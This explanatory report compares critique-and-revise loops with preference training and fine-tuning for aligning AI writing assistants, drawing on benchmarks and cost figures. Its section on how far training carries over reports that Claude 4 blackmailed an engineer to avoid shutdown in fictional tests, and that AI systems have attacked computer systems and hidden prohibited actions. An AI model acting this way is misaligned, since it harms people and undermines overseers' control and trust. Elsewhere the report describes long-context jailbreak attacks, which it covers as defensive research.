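| 60% | about 200 |
| 70% | about 50 |

Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. Ties don't show which output is better, so if a quarter of the comparisons are ties, detecting a 55% win rate takes over 1,000 prompts.

Each pair has to come from a different prompt, so fifty runs on ten stories don't count as 50 pairs. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by ignoring the grouping. The problem is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) handles grouped data and also corrects for the higher chance of a lucky winner when many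 arms are compared at once.

Tests that use average penalties can need fewer prompts, because a count carries more information than a win or a loss. Miller's formula for this case requires the spread between stories, which was 0.956 for the ten stories here. Using that value, a repeat of the court experiment would need about 30 new stories with five runs each to detect a difference of half a penalty point with 80% power, and about 115 to detect a quarter of a point.

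## How the loop compares with preference-trained models

In the fairest comparison between a critique loop and preference training, researchers would take two copies of one model, train one on preference data, and run the other in a loop with its weights fixed. An independent judge would then compare the answers. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came close to this design, but its loop used a reward model and so still depended on preference data.

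### A loop steered by a reward model

In their method, TPO, the writer is also the editor, and a reward model's scores determine which drafts it compares.

1. The writer produces five answers to a request.
2. The reward model scores them, and a program stores each answer with its score.
3. The writer reads the best and worst answers in the store and explains why one is better.
4. It turns that explanation into instructions for improvement.
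5. It follows the instructions to write five new answers, which join the store with their scores.
6. The loop returns to step 3. After two rounds, the user gets the highest-scoring of the 15 answers.

In one example, a user asks for the best universities for studying robotics. An answer that mentions one university scores −6.5, and an answer that lists five scores −0.3. The writer criticizes the weaker answer for having too few universities and too little detail, and suggests adding information on student life, job placement rates and industry partnerships.

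Like RLHF, TPO aims for answers with a high score $r(x,y)$, but it changes the text that the writer reads instead of the weights.

The starting model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had been through SFT but not preference training. Li and colleagues trained a copy with DPO on about 64,000 examples. They also tested Instruct, Meta's fully trained version of Llama 3.1. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 measure how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, and MATH-500 measures the percentage of problems solved.

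| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.1 | 27.8 | 16.8 | 61.8 |
| SFT with TPO | 70.5 | 33.2 | 39.5 | 70.0 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 32.3 | 23.1 | 63.4 |
| Instruct | 59.0 | 36.9 | 34.9 | 66.4 |
| Instruct with TPO | 69.5 | 39.1 | 48.5 | 71.6 |

On Arena-Hard, TPO raised the SFT model's score by 26 points, to well above both trained models. On AlpacaEval, the raw win rate rose by 23 points, but the length-controlled rate, which corrects for judges' preference for longer answers, rose by only 5. Most of the raw gain therefore seems to come from longer answers. After the correction, TPO is about level with DPO and behind Instruct. The Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length, so longer answers may explain part of that gain too.

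Length is a less likely explanation for the improvement in mathematics, where each problem has a right answer. But a majority vote over 15 attempts might have done as well as the loop, given how majority voting performed against Self-Refine in Mirzaei's tests.

TPO also improved Instruct, so a loop can add to preference training. When both used TPO, the SFT model and Instruct scored about the same on Arena-Hard, but Instruct still led by 6 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The SFT model with TPO beat Instruct without TPO on that measure only when it generated 120 answers per request (an initial 20, then five rounds of 20), and the margin was small, 37.8 to 36.9.

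Li and colleagues compared TPO with best-of-N, using GPT-4 as the judge. TPO's answers won 65.2% of comparisons against the best of 30 independent answers and 57.5% against the best of 60. This suggests that the critiques improved the answers beyond what extra attempts alone would achieve. It isn't clear whether the test used 100 prompts in total or 100 from each of three datasets. With 300 prompts, 57.5% is about 2.6 standard errors above an even split, but with 100 it is only 1.5 and could easily be chance.

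TPO failed when the writer was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The average score of its new answers fell over successive rounds, which Li and colleagues attribute to weak instruction following. The small model had already had preference training, unlike the large SFT model, so a capable writer can apparently manage without that training if it can follow instructions.

### What TPO's results leave open

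A general reward model needs preference data and has no information about a shop's returns policy. Even the simpler revision method that Li and colleagues tested for comparison used the reward model to choose which answer to revise, so these experiments don't show how well a loop with only written rules would do.

Results from Li and colleagues help to show whether a reward model's feedback is more useful for training a model or for prompting it at inference time. The team used the same reward model, FsfairX, both to label the training pairs for DPO and to score answers in one version of TPO. That version beat the DPO model by 69.7 to 50.4 on Arena-Hard and by 33.0 to 32.3 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. However, the DPO model gave only one answer per request, while TPO chose from 15. A fairer test would also let the DPO model write 15 answers and have FsfairX pick the best.

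FsfairX also supplies the scores for two of the other benchmarks, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, so using them to evaluate TPO is partly circular. When TPO has optimised its answers against FsfairX, a higher score mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

The version in the table above used a different reward model, so its result on HH-RLHF is better evidence. It raised the SFT model's average score from −4.1 to 0.1, above both Instruct (−0.5) and the version that optimised against FsfairX (−0.6). Circular scoring therefore can't explain the whole gain, although the two reward models may share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

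### TSAN and a second test of TPO

*Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a variant called TSAN and compares it with TPO. In TSAN, the writer reads the four highest-scoring answers, describes the strengths and weaknesses of each, and combines them into a new answer. It then criticises the new answer and writes four revisions, which the reward model scores. Combining answers helps when, for example, one is clearer and another is more accurate.

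Mo and colleagues repeated the main comparison with a newer version of Arena-Hard and with Llama models whose weights they had compressed to about 4 bits each. The loops in this table ran for up to five rounds.

| Model | Arena-Hard 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 22.0 |
| SFT with TPO | 6.0 | 18.3 | 22.2 | 32.0 |
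| SFT with TSAN | 8.5 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 28.2 |
| DPO | 6.3 | 9.5 | 15.8 | 25.8 |
| Instruct | 6.8 | 21.7 | 18.2 | 24.0 |

TPO's large lead over Instruct on Arena-Hard did not reappear. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, both loops scored about twice as high as DPO but lower than Instruct. TSAN outperformed Instruct on Arena-Hard 2, mathematics and two safety tests, but not on AlpacaEval or HH-RLHF, so Mo and colleagues' claim that it outperforms Instruct holds for only some of the tests.

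These results don't necessarily overturn the earlier ones. Instruct solved 66.4% of the MATH-500 problems in Li and colleagues' tests but only 24.0% here. Compression rarely lowers a score that much, so something else in the setup probably differed. Together, the two papers suggest that a loop with a reward model can match or beat a single DPO run, but it is uncertain whether the loop can beat a developer's full training.

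TSAN improved the reward scores of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the small writer that got worse with TPO. Mo and colleagues suggest that comparing several complete answers is easier for a small model than acting on an abstract critique. But they measured the improvement with the same score that TSAN is designed to raise.

TSAN also raised the Arena-Hard 2 scores of newer models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 20B scored 72.5 alone, 75.2 with TPO and 82.8 with TSAN, compared with 84.4 for the larger gpt-oss 120B without a loop. The commercial model Qwen-3-Plus rose from 47.3 to 72.1 with TSAN, but its length-controlled AlpacaEval score fell from 65.1 to 57.6 while its raw score rose. Longer answers could account for most of the apparent gain in such a case.

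### Training a model to run the loop

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to perform the loop themselves. A trained model receives a list of principles with the request and writes a draft, an assessment, a critique and a revision in a single response. The user sees only the revision, or the draft if the model keeps it.

In one example, a user asks for help promoting separatist activities, and the model's first draft is a flat refusal. In its assessment, refusing is right but the draft offers no lawful alternative. The revised answer is still a refusal, but it suggests community forums, educational campaigns and taking part in elections.

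In the first stage of training, GPT-4.1 used a modified version of Reflect, Bell and colleagues' earlier prompted loop, to assess and revise drafts from the model being trained. That model then learned to imitate the resulting examples through SFT. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded revisions that a judge model preferred to the draft. It also rewarded drafts that the judge preferred to those of the untrained model. Without this second reward, the model could have learned to write bad drafts that were easy to improve.

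Bell and colleagues gave the model a random selection from 125 principles with each training prompt, so it had to learn to apply whatever rules it received. They tested it on 16 other principles. No person labelled any training data, but the method still used AI feedback to change the weights, much as RLAIF does.

On these unseen principles, the trained models won 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons against their untrained versions running the prompted loop, counting ties as half a win. The next table also gives the results for only the prompts where both methods revised their drafts. Its last column shows how often the prompted loop revised across all the tests, including those on medicine and finance.

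| Model | Win rate over prompted loop, % | Win rate when both revise, % | Drafts the prompted loop revised, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.5 | 58.6 | not given |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.2 | 64.6 | 21.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0 | 76.9 | 98.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 86.9 | 82.9 | 62.8 |

For Qwen and the larger Olmo, much of the trained model's advantage came from revising more often. The prompted loop left 79% of Qwen's drafts unchanged, while the trained model revised every one. When both methods revised, the results for the two Olmo models were compatible with no difference. For Mistral and Tulu, nearly all of the advantage remained, so training seems to have improved their revisions.

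Frequent revision suited these tests because many of the prompts made the principles hard to follow. On ordinary requests, a model that revises more than 90% of its drafts could make good drafts worse, as other loops have done.

### How reliable the judge was

Claude Opus 4.8 judged all these comparisons. Bell and colleagues chose it because the judges used in training were GPT models. They also hired 162 people, who each compared five pairs of answers from one of the trained models and its baselines. When a clear majority agreed on a pair, they preferred the trained model to the prompted loop 75% of the time. This supports the direction of the result, but it is based on only 76 pairs.

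The judge's individual decisions were less convincing. When the trained model competed with a model that only had the principles in its prompt, Claude agreed with the human majority on 89.5% to 100% of pairs, depending on the subject. When the opponent was the prompted loop, agreement fell to 60.7% on general principles, 55.6% on medicine and 46.7% on finance. Random choices would agree about a third of the time, since both people and Claude could also call a pair similar. Agreement was therefore above chance, but too low to give the exact win rates over the prompted loop much weight.

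On legal questions, Claude's verdicts depended heavily on the number of principles. Qwen's trained version won 12% of comparisons with the prompted loop under 12 legal principles, but 47% under the full list of 53. Bell and colleagues left legal questions out of their main results because they couldn't validate the judge on them.

The trained models' answers were also about twice as long as the prompted loop's. Bell and colleagues therefore compared the answers only where both methods revised and the trained model's answer was no longer than the loop's. The trained Mistral and Tulu still won about three-quarters of these comparisons. The smaller Olmo won only 45%, and the two larger models had too few such answers to analyse. Length therefore probably doesn't explain the gains of Mistral and Tulu, but it may matter for the others.

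### No direct test against RLAIF

Bell and colleagues also trained a copy of the smaller Olmo with their own version of Constitutional AI, including its reinforcement learning stage. The model trained with Reflect-Reasoning won 77.1% of comparisons against it on general principles, 59.0% on finance and 72.4% on medicine, even though the Constitutional AI model also had the principles in its prompt. These tests measure how well a model follows unfamiliar rules, whereas Constitutional AI trains a model on a fixed list, so they don't show which method is better at enforcing a fixed list.

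No published study seems to directly compare a purely prompted loop with a model trained by RLAIF. *Statutory AI* (2026) compares a loop based on legal norms with a method labelled Constitutional AI, but that method consists of four rounds of prompted critique and revision without any training. According to both of the study's judges, those four rounds reduced the models' vulnerability by at least 42 percentage points compared with their first answers.

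The Reflect-Reasoning results allow a rough indirect comparison because the trained Olmo model faced both the prompted loop and the Constitutional AI model. Suppose that win rates follow the formula used for reward models, so the logarithm of the odds of winning equals the gap between two scores. On general principles, the trained model beat the prompted loop 66.8% of the time and the Constitutional AI model 77.1% of the time. The loop's score would then exceed that of the Constitutional AI model by

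$$\ln\frac{0.771}{0.229}-\ln\frac{0.668}{0.332}\approx 0.51$$

This corresponds to a win rate of about 63% for the prompted loop. The same calculation gives 40% on finance and 45% on medicine. Real judgements don't always follow this formula, and the judge was unreliable for comparisons involving the loop. So the estimates don't favour either method overall, and a direct test would be better evidence.

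The 2023 comparison of RLAIF with RLHF by Lee, Phatale and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because both methods change the model's weights. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), human evaluators had no statistically significant preference between the two on summaries and helpful dialogue. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also mentions a direct version of RLAIF, in which the labelling model scores answers during reinforcement learning.

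The 2025 review also cites work suggesting that many of RLAIF's gains come from using a much stronger model to give feedback. The same could be true of Reflect-Reasoning, since GPT-4.1 wrote its first training examples. Bell and colleagues partly tested this by using the untrained Tulu model as the judge during reinforcement learning. The resulting model still beat the prompted loop in 79.7% of comparisons, up from 64.4% after the first stage alone. Reinforcement learning therefore helped without a stronger judge, although the model had already learned from GPT-4.1's examples.

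### Rules that can change overnight

The clearest advantage of a prompted loop is that its rules are easy to change. If a shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the editor can apply the new policy to customer replies the next morning, while a model that learned the old period in training may keep citing 30 days.

Reflect-Reasoning shows that training doesn't always remove this flexibility, because its models also receive the rules with each request. But it requires access to the weights, which many commercial models don't offer. It also has no explicit way to prioritize one principle over another, whereas a prompted loop's instructions can include a priority line.

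The loop also leaves a readable record. If a customer complains, the shop can find the draft, the rule the editor applied and the change that followed. A preference-trained model may give the same answer without such a record, and the people who labelled its training data may never have written down their reasons.

The record is useful for finding mistakes, but it may not explain why the model wrote what it did. In Constitutional AI, revisions often improved even when the critiques were inaccurate. Bell and colleagues likewise warn that their models' final answers might not follow from the written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the record may leave out some of the reasoning behind a draft.

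### Behaviour where no editor runs

Preference training can affect answers that no editor checks. This matters when users see an answer word by word as the model writes it, or when someone downloads the model and runs it without the loop. It matters even more when the model can act. If the shop's assistant can issue refunds, correcting its reply afterwards won't recover money it has already sent. The editor would have to check each action before the assistant takes it, and any action that bypassed the check would depend on the writer's training.

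Rules in a prompt can also lose their effect in long conversations. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested this in *Constitutional Adapters* by attacking Qwen3.5-4B with prompts designed to make it help with harmful requests. Safety instructions in the prompt worked well at first. But when the researchers inserted enough text from old books between the instructions and the attack, the model resisted less often than it did without the instructions.

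Lowet and Kurzeja also trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model while its original weights stay fixed. They used about 18,000 stories and advice conversations that followed Anthropic's constitution for Claude, none of which contained a harmful request. They subtracted the effect of training on similar documents without moral content to isolate the effect of the constitution. The adapters kept working in long contexts, and they raised the rate of successful defence by about 30 percentage points when the attacker built up to a harmful request over several turns.

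The adapters raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points and made the model worse at coding and using tools. Operators can adjust an adapter's strength while the model is in use, but teaching it a different set of principles takes new documents and more training.

This is evidence against relying on a long-running writer to keep following its instructions, but weaker evidence against a loop. An editor that gets the rules in a new context for each check avoids most of the problem, unless the draft or source material is very long. The experiment also used small models (at most 8 billion parameters) and did not include a critique loop.

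### How far the training carries over

In situations the loop doesn't check, training is better only if its effects extend to them, and they don't always. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed this mainly to a gap in the model's safety training, nearly all of which had used ordinary chat, while the tests let the model act through tools.

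Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced dilemmas similar to those in the test and refused to misbehave. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set brought it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

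A less similar set of examples worked better. In these, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on them produced the same improvement on the original test with 1/28 as much text as the larger set, and better results in the audits. Claude had reviewed each conversation against the relevant part of its constitution and rewritten the advice, a step much like a critique loop. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of about 1%.

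Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found further evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining* that explanations affect what a model learns from examples. They first trained two models, each on documents about a different set of principles, then gave both identical fine-tuning on desired behaviour. The models could end up with different values.

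Lindsey, also at Anthropic, was less optimistic in an update seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results. According to Lindsey, alignment training often generalises poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions.

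The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over to very different situations, but that the more obvious training did not. In one of their tests, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had another name, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character.

Training a model on pairs of a team's own customer letters is probably closer to the narrow kind of training. The model's letters should improve, but it may not apply the same standards when it starts issuing refunds. A loop that checks only letters would also miss the refunds, but the team would know they were unchecked.

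## When missing training data favours the loop

Teams often choose a critique loop because they have no training data. This is a good reason if they lack realistic prompts to train on, but missing human labels alone don't favour the loop over RLAIF, which already uses a model's labels instead. The loop also has the advantage when a team can't change the model's weights, keeps changing its rules, or answers too few requests to make training worthwhile.

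### What each method needs

The table shows whether each method is still possible when one thing is missing and everything else is available.

| What is missing | RLHF | RLAIF | SFT | Critique loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference labels | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Example answers | Yes, starting from a model that follows instructions | Yes, on the same condition | Only with answers that a model writes | Yes |
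| Realistic prompts | Only with invented prompts | Only with invented prompts | Only with invented prompts | Yes, but testing is harder |
| Permission to train on records | Not with those records | Not with those records | Not with those records | Yes, if the models may read them |
| Access to weights | No | No | No | Yes |
| A stable standard | New labels and training after each change | New AI labels and training after each change | New examples and training after each change | Yes, by editing the standard |

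Human labels are expensive because training uses so many. Ouyang and colleagues needed rankings for about 33,000 prompts in 2022, and Wang and colleagues collected feedback on 81,642 answers in 2025. At the prices Lambert gives, labelling the 64,000 examples in Li and colleagues' DPO run would cost at least $64,000 with people and less than $640 with a model. A small organisation without the budget for human labels can probably afford a model's.

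A team without example answers can usually still use RLHF or RLAIF. Most available models already follow instructions, so the team can start from one of them and skip supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT can also use answers written by a model, as when Bai and colleagues trained on a model's revisions of its own answers.

Realistic prompts are harder to replace. A model wrote about 77% of the prompts in Constitutional AI, but those were attempts to provoke harm, which are fairly easy to imagine. It is harder to guess how a tenant will describe a broken boiler and which facts they will leave out. A loop works on each real request as it arrives, so it needs prompts in advance only for testing.

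Permission to use data can depend on the purpose. A hospital's rules may let a model summarise a patient's notes but forbid training on them, because a trained model could repeat private details to someone else. A loop uses the notes only to produce the current answer. However, its drafts, critiques and logs may contain the same details, and if an outside company runs the models, the notes go to that company with every call.

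If the standard keeps changing, the model must be retrained repeatedly under all three methods, even though RLAIF makes relabelling cheap. Bell and colleagues consider training best suited to fixed principles and well-resourced engineering teams. Low volume also weakens the case for training, even when there is enough data, because the cost of training and hosting a model is spread over fewer answers.

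### Fine-tuning commercial models in late 2026

OpenAI's fine-tuning interface lists three methods: SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. According to its documentation page *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI is winding down the service and has closed it to new users. Existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company email quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

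A fine-tuned OpenAI model stops working when OpenAI retires its base model. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists 17 model versions that were due to be shut off that day, along with any fine-tuned copies. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* reports that OpenAI offers SFT only on versions of GPT-4.1. If all this is right, a customer who fine-tunes a model on the last permitted day will be able to use it for about a week.

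The provider of a closed model decides which versions it will tune, by which methods, and how long it will keep the tuned model running, so a team should check these terms before collecting any data. Training an open-weight model avoids this dependence, but then someone has to host it. A team can move a written constitution to a new model in an afternoon, although it should test the loop again.

### Training on fewer than ten examples

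A team with access to a model's weights may need much less data than the large collections suggest. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, an early method that turns a few examples of someone's writing into many preference pairs.

1. SFT briefly trains the model on the person's examples.
2. The model writes several answers to each example's prompt.
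3. The program assumes that the person's text is better than any of the model's answers, and that answers from later versions of the model are better than those from earlier ones.
4. DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs, and the process returns to step 2.

With $D_E$ as the person's examples and $D_t$ as the answers from the model after $t$ passes, the assumed ranking is

$$D_E \succeq D_t \succeq D_{t-1} \succeq \dots \succeq D_0$$

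Seven examples with ten answers to each give 70 new pairs in every pass, and nobody has to label them.

Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on seven texts by each of 20 authors. GPT-4 then judged which method's output sounded most like the author. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons on average, SFT won 65%, and GPT-4 won 59% with the same seven texts in its prompt. Results were similar in a study with 16 human participants, who each supplied four example emails. DITTO won 68.8% of comparisons, SFT 55.5%, GPT-4 with the examples 51.6%, and GPT-4 with a prompt that the participant had written and refined 46.9%. Although many participants were doctoral students with prompting experience, they evidently found it difficult to put their preferences into words.

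One of the researchers also labelled 500 pairs of answers from the original model. Training on those pairs worked less well than DITTO did with four examples. The result comes from one person's labels, but it has a plausible explanation. If both emails in a pair sound generic, choosing between them reveals little about a style that neither has. RLAIF has the same weakness when the model being trained writes both answers.

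DITTO took about 15 minutes to train, compared with 2 for SFT. It also damaged the models' other skills, and some replied to programming requests with "I have no idea how to write code." The researchers avoided this by using the added weights only for writing tasks. A team with a few good letters and an open-weight model should therefore consider a method like DITTO before building a loop, provided the letters will remain good examples for a while.

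### Improving the prompt from scored examples

A team without access to a model's weights can still learn from examples by using them to improve a prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a loop that criticises and revises the prompt instead of the answer.

1. The model tries a few tasks, usually three, with the current prompt. A program records each attempt, its score and any explanation of the score.
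2. A model reads these records and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt scores better on the same tasks, the program tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool.
4. The program picks the next prompt to revise from those that did best on at least one validation task.

When GEPA runs out of attempts, it returns the prompt with the best average score. Step 4 keeps a prompt that is poor overall but good at one kind of task. Across four tasks, the rule in Step 4 gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt so far.

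One prompt in the experiments told a model to write a second search query when the first search had found only part of an answer. It began as a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version explained that the first search usually covers one place or person and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first search found the population of a parish but the question was about the whole region, the second should look for the region's population.

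Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards each attempt for how much it outperforms other attempts at the same task. The table shows scores for Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Before | GRPO, 24,000 attempts | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
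| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average across the six tasks. GRPO won on AIME, where better instructions perhaps help less than better reasoning. The comparison favours a method that learns quickly, since Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO has used up to hundreds of thousands of attempts.

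GEPA also worked on a closed model. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's average from 53.0 to 65.2, and the runs for all six tasks cost $86. A prompt optimised for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 9 points, which suggests that teams may keep some of the gains when their provider retires a model.

GEPA needs less data than most training, but not a negligible amount. Three of the tasks used 150 examples for training and 300 for validation, and even AIME used 90 in total. Each example also needs a way to score the answer. For letters, that would probably mean an LLM judge applying written rules, so a team would have to write much the same standard that a critique loop needs. The team could then use GEPA to improve the prompts for the writer, the editor or both.

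A later replication by Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tried GEPA on two newer open models, with mixed results. On MATH-500, Qwen3.8 27B went from 82.8% to 90.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8%. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, and for Qwen, GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged. In an earlier trial with a carefully written starting prompt, GEPA found no improvement. Spending an hour writing a good prompt by hand may therefore achieve much of the gain.

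### Learning from groups of answers

Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, imitate GRPO without changing any weights. The model writes five answers to each practice problem, and a program marks them against the known solution. If some answers are right and others wrong, the model summarises each one, explains why the right ones succeeded and writes a short lesson. It then adds the lesson to a list, or uses it to correct or delete an earlier lesson. The finished list goes into the prompt for every later request.

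The researchers went through 100 practice problems three times, which took under six hours and cost about $18. They compare this with ReTool, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to use code while solving problems and cost about $10,000 to run. Both columns of scores below show the percentage of AIME problems solved by models that could run code.

| Model | Method | Cost of learning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
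|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | ReTool | $10,000 | 29.6 → 67.0 | 23.1 → 49.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Training-Free GRPO | $4 | 29.1 → 33.5 | 19.5 → 25.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | Training-Free GRPO | $18 | 80.0 → 82.7 | 67.9 → 73.3 |

Cai and colleagues emphasise that their $18 run ended with higher scores than the $10,000 one, but it used DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, a 671-billion-parameter model that was already ahead before it was given any lessons. Between models of equal size with nearly equal starting scores, training added 37 points on the 2024 problems and the list of lessons added 4. The result supports using a stronger model when one is available more than it supports replacing training with lessons.

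The method also depends on knowing the right answers. Without them, DeepSeek gained only 0.7 and 1.0 points. On a small set of web-search questions, the weaker model QwQ-32B did slightly worse with its lessons than without them (25.5% against 27.5%). A charity with no marked examples and a modest model would probably gain little from the method.

Two of the paper's other arguments apply equally to a critique loop. The untrained model kept its other abilities, while training on mathematics with ReTool lowered the model's score on web searches from 31.9% to 18.3%. Providers of commercial models charge only for the requests they handle, while a server dedicated to a trained model costs money even when nobody is using it.

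### Taste that is hard to write as rules

A loop needs someone to describe a good answer. Editors, novelists and experienced lawyers can often recognise good writing more easily than they can describe it, and for such cases the best evidence favours fine-tuning over the loop.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked AI models and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and the prompted models received the same outline of the content, 20 excerpts from the author's work and a description of the author's style that five doctoral students in literature had helped prepare. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author.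 Twenty-eight of the writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 other graduates judged the passages without knowing which came from AI.

The paper reports odds ratios, which make the differences look larger than they are. If readers choose the AI passage with probability $p$, the ratio compares the odds of choosing AI with the odds of choosing the human:

$$R=\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

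The trained writers' ratio of 8.16 for the style of the fine-tuned passages therefore means that they chose the AI passage 74% of the time, about three times as often as the human one. The table converts all the ratios this way.

| Readers | Question | Chose prompted AI, % | Chose fine-tuned AI, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29 | 74 |
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27 | 58 |
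| Other graduates | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51 | 80 |
| Other graduates | Which is better written? | 57 | 70 |

Models prompted with a detailed description and 20 excerpts did not satisfy expert readers, but fine-tuned models did. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test a critique loop, and the prompted models date from 2024, so a current model with an editor might do better. Three features of the text, including cliché density, accounted for about a quarter of the link between sounding like AI and losing the comparison. An editor could look for clichés, but it could not easily look for whatever explains the rest of the link, because nobody has put that into words.

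Experts' accounts of their taste may not be stable either. In interviews for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a related experiment, many writers began to value writing for the process and intention behind it instead of the quality of the prose after learning that they had preferred the AI text. A constitution based on such interviews could therefore fail to predict which text the same experts would choose.

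Ordinary readers, however, rated prompted AI about level with the trained writers on style and slightly better on quality, so prompting was already good enough for them. A charity's clients are probably more like these readers than the novelists.

Fine-tuning cost a median of only $81 per author, including the cost of generating the text. The paper's prices imply training sets of about 1 to 11 million tokens, and results were no better for authors with more text. But few organisations have even a million tokens of first-rate writing in one style, and those that do may lack permission to use it. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that tuning a model on an author's books to imitate that author should not count as fair use under US copyright law. A magazine that owns its archive is in a better position, but it would now need an open-weight model because OpenAI no longer lets new customers fine-tune.

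### A loop still needs test cases

A team with no training data still needs test data. If it tries several versions of its rules and keeps the best one, it risks choosing a version that scored well by luck, the same risk Bøe took with 16 setups.

Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for the size of that luck. Suppose a team tries $k$ versions of a prompt, none of them truly better than the original, on $n$ test cases. The best one will still appear to improve the score by about

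$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the difference between the two versions' scores varies from case to case. In one of their runs, an optimiser called SkillOpt, which edits a page of instructions, tried 20 edits on 50 mathematics problems. With $\sigma$ at 0.24, the formula gives 8.3 points. The apparent gain was 6 points, and on new problems it shrank to 0.4. For a charity that tries ten versions of its rules on 30 old cases with the same spread, the figure is about 9 points, so a smaller improvement would mean very little.

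The remedy is to set aside some cases until the rules are final. A set the size of Bøe's is a realistic start for a team with no data. The team should keep these cases in its own files because OpenAI's service for storing and running such tests was due to close on 30 November 2026, according to the company's *Deprecations*.

### Three decisions

The following organisations are invented, but their constraints are common.

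A small legal charity helps tenants answer letters from their landlords. It has two solicitors, writes about 20 letters a week with a commercial model, and changes its guidance whenever housing law changes. It has no labels, no access to the model's weights, and only a few dozen letters it is proud of. The charity should use a loop, because although RLAIF on an open-weight model would supply the labels, the charity would have to host the model and retrain it after each change in the law, for only about a thousand letters a year.

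The solicitors should first put their rules and two or three good letters into the writer's prompt and see how much an editor would still need to correct. If the writer still breaks rules, they can add an editor that reads the tenant's account and the current guidance. The results for the court statements are encouraging, since the best loop roughly halved the number of broken principles, as counted by GPT-4. The solicitors should write about 30 test cases, hold back ten, and read every letter before it goes out. If they keep disliking letters that meet all the rules, adding good examples to the prompt will probably help more than adding rules.

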